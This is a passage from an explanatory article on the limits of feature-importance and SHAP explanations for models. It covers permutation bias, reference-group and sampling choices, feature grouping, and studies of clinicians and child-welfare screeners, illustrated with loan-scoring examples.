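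Strobl and colleagues recommend using a different kind of tree that doesn't favour features with many categories, and fitting each tree to a sample drawn without replacement. With both changes, the weights became reliable. Nembrini, König and Wright later corrected the impurity measure itself in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018), with a method almost as fast as the original. Either remedy deals with this bias, but a bar chart doesn't show whether a lender has used one.

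### Impossible applicants

Shuffling a column creates unrealistic cases when features are related. Suppose the lender records both the total an applicant owes and their monthly repayments. Shuffling the repayments creates applicants who owe nothing and repay £900 a month. The training data contains no one like this, so the model's output for them is unreliable, and the column's permutation importance depends partly on how extreme that output is.

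Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. To measure the effect of such shuffling, they simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients and made two of the features strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three features with the same coefficients, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The order was correct in a linear model, because it extends a straight line beyond the data and the true relationship in this simulation was also linear.

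Permutation importance can be misleading for linear models. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear model with interactions to a standard set of Boston house prices. The most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a permutation importance of about 220. Its importance fell to about 0.72 when they shuffled the column in a way that kept the cases realistic. The change in shuffling method had much less effect on a random forest for the same houses.

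SHAP calculations can create impossible cases too. The linear model valued one house at $6,000, yet the tax rate had a SHAP value of $448,000 for that house. This happened because the calculation included unrealistic combinations of feature values, for which the model predicted prices as low as −$1 million.

Most remedies avoid testing the model on impossible cases. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a column only among cases with similar values for related features. Repayments would then move only between applicants who owe about the same. Hooker and Mentch also recommend either dropping or shuffling the column, then refitting the model before measuring the error. When they refitted a model of hourly bicycle rentals in this way, temperature went from important to quite unimportant.

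These remedies can understate the importance of related columns. If the lender deletes the repayments column, the new model can get nearly the same information from the total owed, and vice versa. Both columns can therefore end up with weights near zero, even though debt matters a great deal. In a simulation by Borgonovo and colleagues, the true importance of each of two features fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when the features became strongly correlated, although their coefficients did not change. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing related columns together to measure their joint contribution. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also scores related columns as a group.

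According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, the higher weights that ordinary shuffling gives to correlated columns may or may not be a fault, depending on the purpose. In genetics, for instance, high weights on a cluster of correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant that matters. The conditional version of shuffling is more useful to a loan officer who wants to know what a column adds to the rest of the file.

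### Equally accurate models with different weights

If the total owed and the repayments carry much the same information, one model might rely on the first and another on the second, and both could predict equally well. Their weights would differ, but each set would be correct for its own model. If the lender replaced one model with the other, its published percentages would change even though its applicants and its accuracy had not.

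Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The effect can be large. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. On the measure it used, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset, 0.02 for the anneal dataset and −0.22 for the bank dataset.

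Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range, from the lowest to the highest weight that any sufficiently accurate model gives a feature. Their weight is the model's error after shuffling the feature's values divided by its error before, so 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature and 2 means shuffling doubles the error. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they studied models that predict the score, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

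| Features | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 1.77 | 3.61 |

The ranges don't overlap, so every accurate model considered relied less on race and sex than on the other three features. But the range for race and sex includes both no reliance and a 56% rise in error. Applying this range to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one of the models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, directly or through related information.

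A range is harder to read than a single percentage, but there are other ways to display the weights. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods that show the whole distribution of weights, or only the rankings that hold across all the good models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a simpler dashboard that puts one model's top three features next to the three that most often rank highest in the other near-optimal models. Such checks may not need thousands of models. In the decision-tree comparison, using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised the agreement for the bank dataset from −0.22 to 0.64.

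## Why can two SHAP explanations of the same prediction disagree?

Two SHAP charts of the same prediction by the same model can differ. SHAP software leaves inputs out to measure their effect, but most models can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes another value, and there are several reasonable ways to choose it.

The simplest option is a fixed baseline. The developer picks one set of values, such as zero or the average for every column, and the software uses them whenever a feature is missing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe fixed baselines as efficient but highly sensitive to the values chosen. For example, zero is a plausible value for missed payments but not for age, where it would make the comparison case a newborn.

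The other two common methods use real cases. Marginal sampling takes the missing values from anyone in the reference group, regardless of what is already known about the applicant. Conditional sampling takes them only from people who match the applicant on the known features. Research papers often call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational".

| Stand-in | Question behind the chart |
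|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Why does this applicant's score differ from that of one particular comparison case? |
| Marginal sampling | Which inputs move the model's output away from the group's average? |
| Conditional sampling | How much does each fact about the applicant help someone guess the score? |

Less common options include drawing values only from cases with a particular output, such as approved applications. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants under identical computing conditions. The variants fell into groups with similar rankings, and the charts that used a baseline of zeros did not match those that sampled real cases.

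### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference group alone can completely change a SHAP chart. The lender's applicant with a missed payment and high debt scores 60 points. The table shows this applicant's SHAP values with each of four groups of past applicants as the reference group.

| Reference group | Group's average score | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 22.5 | +26.25 | +11.25 |
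| Those who missed a payment | 45 | 0 | +15 |
| Those with high debt | 30 | +30 | 0 |
| Those with neither | 10 | +30 | +20 |

All of these charts are correct. In the second row, everyone in the group has missed a payment, so learning that the applicant has too doesn't change the expected score. This chart could suit an officer who handles only customers in arrears and wants to know how one differs from the others. But a reader who doesn't know about the reference group would probably take the zero to mean that the model ignores missed payments, when it adds at least 20 points for a missed payment.

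People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, according to research cited by Kumar and colleagues. A SHAP chart compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be an outcome that anyone expected or could get. For example, the lender's average is 22.5 points, but the only possible scores are 10, 20, 30 and 60. A refused applicant is more likely to wonder why they didn't get the score of someone the lender approved. If the lender approves only people with neither problem, the last row gives that comparison.

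In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. They suggest that a lender could compare a refused applicant with a baseline case that has the same unchangeable features, such as age. Those features would then get no bar, and the chart would show only features the applicant can change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to understand how the chart depends on it. Sometimes there is no obvious choice.

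### A column that the model ignores

The features in the loan example are independent, so marginal and conditional sampling give the same charts. Suppose another lender's model gives every applicant 10 points and adds 40 for a missed payment. The lender's table also has a postcode flag, which the model ignores. The flag is present for the 25% of applicants who missed a payment, and no others. The average score is 20, and an applicant with a missed payment scores 50.

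| Known about the applicant | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payment | 50 | 50 |
| Postcode flag | 20 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The methods differ only when the postcode flag is known and the payment record is not. Marginal sampling draws the payment record from all applicants, so the expected score stays at 20. Conditional sampling draws it only from applicants with the flag, all of whom missed a payment, so the expected score rises to 50. Under conditional sampling, whichever of the flag and the missed payment becomes known first therefore adds 30 points, and the other adds nothing.

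| SHAP value | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +30 | +15 |
| Postcode flag | 0 | +15 |

In the conditional chart, the flag gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom, which covers only features that never change the expected score, because the flag does change it under conditional sampling. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure to argue against conditional sampling.

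Real data can produce the same effect. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features for each patient. The model used only three of the features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

Conditional sampling also has trouble when few people match the applicant. If no other applicant earns exactly £31,417, income alone identifies the applicant, and the expected score jumps straight to the final one. If nobody shares any of the applicant's values, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal bar. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data, body mass index and sex ended up with identical SHAP values. Counting people as a match if their values are close enough reduces the problem, but the SHAP values then depend on the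 chosen cutoff.

Two charts labelled "SHAP" may use different methods. Lundberg and Lee's definition is conditional, but their KernelSHAP program uses marginal sampling. The original TreeSHAP estimates conditional expectations, yet it would still give the postcode flag zero because no branch of the trees uses it. Janzing and colleagues note that the developers later changed the tree software to the marginal version.

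### Checking for discrimination

Suppose the postcode flag marks a neighbourhood where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and an auditor wants to know whether the lender discriminates against them. The marginal chart correctly shows that the model does not use the flag. But every applicant from the neighbourhood scores 50 and everyone else scores 10, so an auditor relying on the chart could wrongly conclude that residents fare no worse than other applicants.

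The conditional chart correctly shows that someone who knows the flag can predict the score. But the auditor might make the opposite mistake and order the lender to delete the postcode column, which would not change any score. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional chart can make a model appear to break a rule against using some feature even when the model complies.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for the conditional chart in such checks. They fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when they included it in the conditional calculation, because it is related to the inputs. In the same way, a lender could test whether its model depends indirectly on a sensitive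 feature it deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find inputs that stand in for a sensitive feature, such as checking which ones correlate with it.

The size of a conditional bar is a poor measure of discrimination, because it depends on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a duplicated column, and the original loan example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the first lender also has a postcode flag that coincides exactly with missed payments and that its model ignores. These are the conditional SHAP values for the applicant with 60 points, with and without the flag among the features:

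| Feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +26.25 | +12.5 |
| High debt | +11.25 | +12.5 |
| Postcode flag | | +12.5 |

The lender uses the same model in both audits, but the missed payment counts for more than twice as much as debt in the first, while all three features count equally in the second. Even combined, the missed payment and the flag get only 25 points in the second audit, compared with 26.25 for the missed payment in the first.

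Neither kind of chart shows whether it is fair to add 40 points for a missed payment. To judge that, the auditor would need to compare different groups' scores with their repayment rates. Developers can also manipulate an explanation to make a discriminatory model look fair.

An auditor who knows something about causes can also use the method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which accounts for how a change in one feature causes changes in others and divides each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. If something about living in the neighbourhood made people miss payments, the flag would get 15 points, all indirect, but it would get none if living there and missing payments merely had a common cause. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it requires a causal claim about the neighbourhood that can't be inferred from the lender's table.

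### True to the model or true to the data

The existence of several versions weakens a common argument for SHAP, that Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem starts from a table of what each coalition of features is worth and doesn't specify how to derive that table from a model. Each way of deriving it gives its own unique Shapley values, so they consider uniqueness meaningless as a reason to trust any one set of values.

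They also show that conditional SHAP values can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model adds 100 points for a missed payment and 1 point for a recent loan application elsewhere. A third of applicants have both, a third have only the missed payment, and a third have only the recent application. For an applicant with both, the recent application gets a conditional SHAP value of about −7.9, even though the model adds a point for it. The value is negative because applicants with a recent application are less likely to have missed a payment. A reader would naturally conclude that applying elsewhere lowers the score.

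Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, for which they prove a uniqueness result that refers to the model itself. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with a causal argument that distinguishes an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the program. A postcode and a missed payment may be connected in the real world, but inside the program the inputs alone cause the output, and anyone can change one entry without changing the rest. To measure the effect of an entry, the software should therefore leave the other entries as they usually are. Marginal sampling does this, and it doesn't require knowing how the real circumstances are related.

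The two papers disagree about a side effect of averaging over a group. Suppose a model adds 20 points for each of two independent features, one found in 10% of applicants and the other in 50%. An applicant with both gets 18 points for the rare feature and 10 for the common one. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, since the model gives both features the same weight. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the rare feature sets the applicant further apart from the average.

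Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional sampling a catch-22. The conditional version needs a second set of models to describe how the features are related, and its results depend on which columns are included. Like shuffling a column, the marginal version can run the model on impossible cases.

Chen and colleagues replied to this criticism that both versions are sound, and that the choice depends on whether the reader wants an explanation that is true to the model or true to the data. In the first of two tests, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value with each version. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

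In the second setting, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes. A biologist cares about the genes rather than the model, which may have selected one gene from a related group more or less arbitrarily.

The loan result is less impressive than it sounds. For a linear model, a marginal SHAP value is almost by definition the effect of setting a feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was very unlikely to do worse. The gene result also depended on the type of model. When Chen and colleagues used a model that spreads its weight over related genes, marginal SHAP values could reflect those relationships too.

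The distinction still helps a reader with a single clear purpose. A loan officer who wants to know why the program produced this score needs the marginal chart. An auditor looking for discrimination needs both charts to see what the model uses and what its scores reveal. Researchers have not settled on one version, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still sets out both.

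### When the decisive feature gets no bar

Some objections apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. With two inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets 5, although one value is ten times the other. Shapley's rule credits them equally because the expected output stays at zero until both values are known.

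Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a more fundamental objection, based on a proof that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. They call a set of features sufficient if its values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

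Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. Converted into loan scores, it looks like this, with all four kinds of applicant equally common:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 30 | 30 |
| No missed payment | 40 | 0 |

An applicant with a missed payment and high debt scores 30, against an average of 25. Any applicant with a missed payment scores 30, whatever their debt. Yet the missed payment has a SHAP value of zero, and debt gets all 5 points of the difference from the average. If the missed payment becomes known first, it raises the expected score from 25 to 30. If it becomes known after the debt, it lowers the expected score from 35 to 30, so the two changes average to zero.

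Whether the chart is misleading depends on what a SHAP value is supposed to measure. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and critics call scores that break this rule misleading. Someone who doesn't accept the rule can accept all the critics' proofs and still use SHAP.

The problem also occurs outside small, contrived examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments that found it in publicly available models. Létoffé and colleagues add examples in which the output changes smoothly with the inputs, as it does in many real models. Neither result shows how often a loan officer or a nurse would encounter the problem.

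The critics have also proposed corrected scores that keep Shapley's rule but give a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains that a feature gets credit when adding it turns a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. In the example above, the missed payment would get 1 and debt 0. Game theorists have long measured the power of voters in a similar way.

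The corrected scores also depend on choices. For the original applicant with 60 points, only the missed payment and the debt together guarantee exactly 60, so each gets 0.5. But Létoffé and colleagues also allow a tolerance, so that small changes in the output don't count. If the lender treats any score within 30 points of 60 as the same result, the missed payment alone guarantees that result and gets all the credit. The corrected scores also no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the applicant's score, or by how many points.

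Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from corrected scores and ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top three features. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but the average overlap varied widely between datasets. It was 0 for images of handwritten digits, where a reader would see almost entirely different top features. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 for a census dataset, and 0.84 for a standard dataset of iris flowers, where the top features would be much the same.

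### Conflicting explanations at the bedside

Other explanation methods disagree with SHAP and with each other. Sarpong and Commey summarise an influential 2022 study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the variables in the same order. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better software will not remove the problem.

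The clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) were less troubled by disagreement between explanations than researchers are. Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units looked at a prototype tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, while the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently.

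The disagreement did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because the staff would examine the patient anyway. Three of the 14, though, warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

However, all the alerts in the interviews were correct. On a real ward, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and a clinician may look at the explanation to judge that. The study also recorded opinions about a prototype, not decisions about patients. Twelve of the clinicians said in some form that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning. One doctor preferred the second method because it "fits with my ground truth". A clinician who has misjudged a patient and sees two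 conflicting charts may well find that one of them supports the misjudgement.

The clinicians' relaxed attitude also depends on having a patient to examine, whereas a refused loan applicant usually has only the lender's letter. If the lender compared the 60-point applicant with other people who had missed a payment, the letter would give high debt as the only reason.

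## What should count as one factor, and on what scale should it be shown?

The lender's charts have had one bar for the payment record and one for debt because the example started with those two features. On a real project, someone has to choose the bars. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) listed the choice of an explanation's basic units among the open problems of their field, along with how many units it should contain and how they should combine. They called the units "cognitive chunks" and expected the right ones to depend on the reader's experience. A doctor may think of "neurological disorder" as one thing, while a model has a separate column for each disease.

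The developer has to decide what counts as one factor, because SHAP divides a prediction among whatever factors it is given. Shapley's axioms hold whether those factors are 461 columns or five groups of columns, but the choice can change both the numbers on the chart and their order.

### Columns made for the model

Many models accept only numbers, so developers use one-hot encoding, which turns each category into a separate yes-or-no column. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records with 12 features, which became 106 columns after one-hot encoding. A chart of those columns would have 15 bars for occupation alone. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, point out that such a chart could attribute a non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer to the same fact twice,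 once as "smoker=yes" being 0 and once as "smoker=no" being 1.

Developers also standardise numbers by replacing each value with its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, showed people a house-price explanation that used such numbers. One participant asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant, and another, who worked in real estate, wondered if a similar figure meant the home had less than one room.

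Other columns summarise data or fill gaps in it. The heart-surgery clinicians found features such as a patient's average pulse harder to interpret than the original signal. Satellite operators in another project were confused when a display didn't distinguish real readings from values that software had filled in.

### One fact in two columns

Suppose a lender's table records missed payments in two columns that always agree. The model adds 20 points for each column that shows a missed payment, and 25% of past applicants have missed one. It also adds 40 points for high debt, which half of past applicants have, regardless of their payment record. A new applicant has both problems. The model has no interactions, so each SHAP value is the points added times the share of past applicants without the problem.

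| Factor | One bar per column | One bar per fact |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | +20 | +20 |
| Missed payment, first column | +15 | +30 |
| Missed payment, second column | +15 | |

Debt comes first when the chart has one bar per column, but the missed payment comes first by a wide margin when there is one bar per fact. Conditional sampling gives the same numbers here, so changing the type of SHAP doesn't help. The problem is worse on short lists, because a fact that the table records in six columns could fill a fraud analyst's list of six factors or miss it altogether.

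The flood-insurance example has the same problem. Its longest bar was for one type of basement, at −0.0407. Adding up the related columns among the five largest moves the basement from first place to third, at −0.0224, behind the cause of damage (+0.0401) and the building's age (+0.0272). Columns further down the list could change these totals, but three factors would still give a homeowner a better idea of the model than five columns.

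### Conditions that count only together

Adding up columns has its own complication. Suppose a fraud model adds 90 points to a payment's score only if the card is new, the delivery address is new and the amount is unusually large. The comparison case is an ordinary payment that meets none of these conditions. Whatever order the three conditions become known in, the score rises only when the last one does. Each condition is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 30 points.

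The designer now wants to combine the new card and the new address into one factor called "account details". Adding their SHAP values gives 60 points. But the designer could instead combine them before the calculation, so that they always become known together. The calculation then has only two factors and two possible orders, and each factor comes last in one of those orders.

| Method | Account details | Large amount |
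|---|---|---|
| Add up the SHAP values afterwards | +60 | +30 |
| Treat account details as one player | +45 | +45 |

Both rows add up to 90. In the second row, the large amount gains 15 points even though the designer only regrouped the other two conditions.

The second method calculates group Shapley values, using the SHAP formula with groups in place of features. *groupShapley* (2021) proposes this method for explanations and compares its results with sums of ordinary SHAP values. Grouping also greatly reduces computation, since eight groups have only 256 coalitions, however many columns they contain.

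Ordinary SHAP divides a joint effect equally among the features that produce it, while the group version divides it equally among those features' groups. With marginal sampling, the two methods therefore always agree if no interaction in the model involves more than two features, so a designer with a linear model can add up the bars in each group.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue that lenders should use group values, which treat related columns as one factor. In one of their examples, a borrower has 40 payments that are more than three months late and no other late payments. Either these late payments or one other feature would be enough to bring the predicted risk of default close to 100%. If the table has one column for payments more than three months late and another for payments less late than that, the second column is zero and gets no credit, so the late payments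 and the other feature get 50 percentage points each. If the table instead has one column for all late payments and another for those more than three months late, both contain 40. Three columns then share the credit equally, and the late payments get 67 points in total, even though the borrower and the predictions are the same. The group value for late payments is 50 points in both cases.

In another example, the summed contribution of late payments falls when the borrower's record gets worse. On a scale where 1 is a probability of 100%, a borrower with three shorter and three longer delays gets a sum of 1.25 for late payments, and a third feature gets −0.25. If all six delays are long, the sum falls to 1.00. The group value is about 1.00 in both cases. Chen and colleagues found a similar fall with a model of real credit data. But all their calculations used a baseline of zeros, so it isn't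 clear how often a lender with a sensible reference group would see the problem.

Some readers will want to see the values of the individual factors in a group. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, divides each group's value among its members by counting only the orders in which members of the same group arrive consecutively. In the fraud example, the new card and the new address get 22.5 points each, and the large amount keeps its 45.

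### A bar for the combination

A designer can also give the interaction its own bar. With interaction values, the original loan applicant's chart would have three bars: 22.5 for the missed payment, 7.5 for debt and 7.5 for having both. The third bar shows a loan officer that the model treats the combination as worse than the two problems added together.

SHAP software can calculate interaction values for pairs of features in tree models, but pairs aren't enough for the fraud example. Each of the three pairs gets 45 points, for a total of 135, and each single condition gets −15 to bring the total back to 90. An analyst would conclude that a new card by itself makes a payment look safer, when it actually has no effect. A single bar labelled "new card, new address and large amount together: +90" would be accurate and much easier to read.

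Nobody could look through every combination, since 461 features form 106,030 pairs, before counting larger groups. Interaction bars are practical for a few large combinations that the reader would recognise, and someone has to find them in advance.

### Sibyl and the 461 columns

The screeners had trouble with the SHAP chart for the Colorado child-welfare model, mostly because of the model's columns. The chart should have been about as simple as SHAP charts get, because the model is a LASSO regression (a linear model whose fitting method sets many coefficients to zero) with no interactions between columns.

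Zytek and colleagues designed Sibyl over a year of work with 19 screeners and supervisors. They first tried the tool with 12 data scientists and social scientists to find obvious faults. Thirteen of the 19 then took part in the main study. Each participant watched a short video and received seven descriptions of possible abuse, with the risk scores and the tool. For each case they decided whether to investigate and then said which displays had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses, and the 12 scientists completed 75.

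| Display | Screeners who found it helpful | First group |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each factor to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Typical factor values for each score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Effect of changing a factor | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global importance of each factor | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of case analyses. The contributions page led by too much to dismiss, but it also opened first, and screeners are used to deciding quickly. The global importance page might have done better in training, where the screeners had suggested using it.

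The first version listed all the factors, including many with almost no effect. One participant asked to see only the ones that mattered, so the final version shows ten unless the user asks for more.

Age was confusing because the model had one column for the child's age in years and others for age brackets, such as under one year old. A bracket could have a long bar while the age in years had none. On the page for trying out changes, a user could also change the age without changing the bracket, so a child could be listed as one year old and also as a teenager. Zytek and colleagues combined such columns into one factor and added their contributions, which is exact for a linear model.

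Screeners also disliked reading "child has siblings: False", so the final version says that the child does not have siblings. A hurried reader can easily miss the "False" in the original wording.

Better wording could not fix every factor. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the risk score considerably, and wrote that this was something they "can't imagine is protective". The chart was probably an accurate account of the model. Perhaps the agency has fewer details about families it has never dealt with before, in which case a missing date would suggest that a family had no earlier contact with the agency. But a screener can't tell this from a blue bar, so the developers would have to explain the column or remove it from the model.

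The study did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. To protect privacy, the researchers combined real descriptions of abuse with artificial factor values, so they had no real outcomes to check the decisions against. This may also be why one participant complained of discrepancies between the referral and the tool. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition. The 91.8% therefore measures how much people liked the contributions, and they may have liked them partly for confirming what they already thought.

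### Turning columns back into factors

*The Need for Interpretable Features*, by Zytek and colleagues, draws on this project and four others to list the properties that a feature may need. Developers want features that predict the outcome and that the model can accept. Decision makers need other properties, and a feature can be ideal for the model without having any of them.

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
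|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the reader knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The reader's usual way of putting it | "gender is female: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | Missing date of birth |
| Trackable | A clear link to the original data | A filled-in value with no warning |
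| Simulatable | Enough detail to recalculate the value | "Test grade over time" |

The list also includes abstract concepts, such as a student's "participation", which experts calculate from hours of video watched and homework attempted. Zytek and colleagues call the list partial, and they based it on experience rather than on tests of each property. It is still useful because it separates problems with different remedies, since a copy editor can make "x12" readable but only someone who knows the domain can say whether a missing date of birth is meaningful.

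Standard software converts data into the form a model needs, but it often cannot convert an explanation back into the data's original form. *Pyreal* describes a program for doing so. The next table combines its methods with some from the list of properties.

| What the model receives | What the reader sees | What happens to the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| One column per category | One factor, with the category | Add them up |
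| Standardised income | Income in dollars | No change |
| Square root of a quantity | The quantity itself | No change |
| Age bracket | The person's age | Keep the bracket's value |
| Filled-in value | The value, marked as filled in | No change |
| Latitude and longitude | Name of the neighbourhood | Add them up |

Such a program has limits. If the model receives only the total number of earlier referrals, no later calculation can divide the bar between physical and emotional abuse. Where three or more features interact, adding up their bars can give a different answer from treating them as one factor, as in the fraud example.

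To test the program, Zytek and colleagues asked 94 people to rate SHAP charts that used either the model's own columns or the converted factors, on a scale from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). People with little data experience and no real-estate experience gave the converted charts an average of 3.06 and the charts with the model's columns 2.40. People with more data experience but no real-estate background preferred the model's columns, by 3.01 to 2.73. Those who worked in real estate rated the two kinds of housing chart similarly, with 2.88 for the converted factors and 2.72 for the model's columns.

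In a second study, 20 people saw both versions side by side. Those with little data experience chose the converted chart in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the rest chose it in 61 of 80. The direct comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who see "San Bruno" next to a pair of coordinates are likely to choose the name. Even the better charts got only middling scores when people saw them alone.

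### Explaining a different person

It is fairly safe to convert the labels on a chart, but not to convert the data before calculating the SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts income from census data. Without changing the model, they replaced each person's exact age with the median age of one of 12 brackets. For one person, the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in the ranking of factors.

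A lender could deliberately choose age brackets to avoid appearing to discriminate by age. Hwang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the brackets that make age look least important. On two datasets, at least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's original yes-or-no decision, so checking the totals would not have exposed most of them. On one dataset, merging the White and Black categories reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero.

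Patel's more recent experiment suggests that ordinary brackets, not chosen to mislead, distort explanations less. Patel compared explanations for 120 people using exact ages with explanations using six sets of age brackets. With all six sets, the SHAP value of age changed by more than the slight variation Patel had measured between KernelSHAP runs, but the ranking of the factors hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. This is compatible with the findings of Hwang and colleagues, who were partly looking for the worst case. In a related test, they retrained the model for each set of brackets and report that age moved by as many as 20 places. Their data had only eight features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, which makes large moves easier.

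Patel also proves that, with KernelSHAP, the bracketed chart is identical to an explanation of the same model for a person with the bracket's representative age, compared with a reference group whose ages have been replaced in the same way. With three equally wide brackets, everyone under 41.3 is treated as 29.2 years old, so a 40-year-old applicant would get an accurate explanation of the score of someone aged 29.

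### Who should draw the groups?

Someone who knows the subject has to decide which columns describe the same thing. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping columns if developers could reasonably have recorded the same information in another way, such as late payments split by length of delay. A ratio belongs with the numbers it comes from. Columns also belong together if a worse value in any of them should always make the whole group look worse. Late payments and income fail this last test because a borrower could miss another payment and get a pay rise in the same month.

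In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) set similar standards for models that use concepts instead of raw inputs. The concepts should keep the relevant information, overlap little and be immediately meaningful to people. In their example, a doctor looking at a tumour thinks about how irregular the tissue is, not about single pixels.

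Invented concepts make an explanation harder to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people used explanations to predict or check a system's answers, and newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. The explanations were not SHAP charts, but the result is a reason to use groups that readers already know. A loan officer knows what "payment history" means but would need a definition of "financial resilience index" every time.

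Grouping can also hide the effects of individual features. If one column in a group adds 20 points and another subtracts 18, the group shows +2 and looks unimportant. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide race in a broad factor called "socioeconomic factors". A lender can guard against this by having loan officers and developers agree on the groups before anyone sees the results, by keeping sensitive features separate, and by giving auditors the ungrouped values. Hwang and colleagues add that audits should cover the preparation of the data as well as the model.

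### Log-odds, percentages and percentiles

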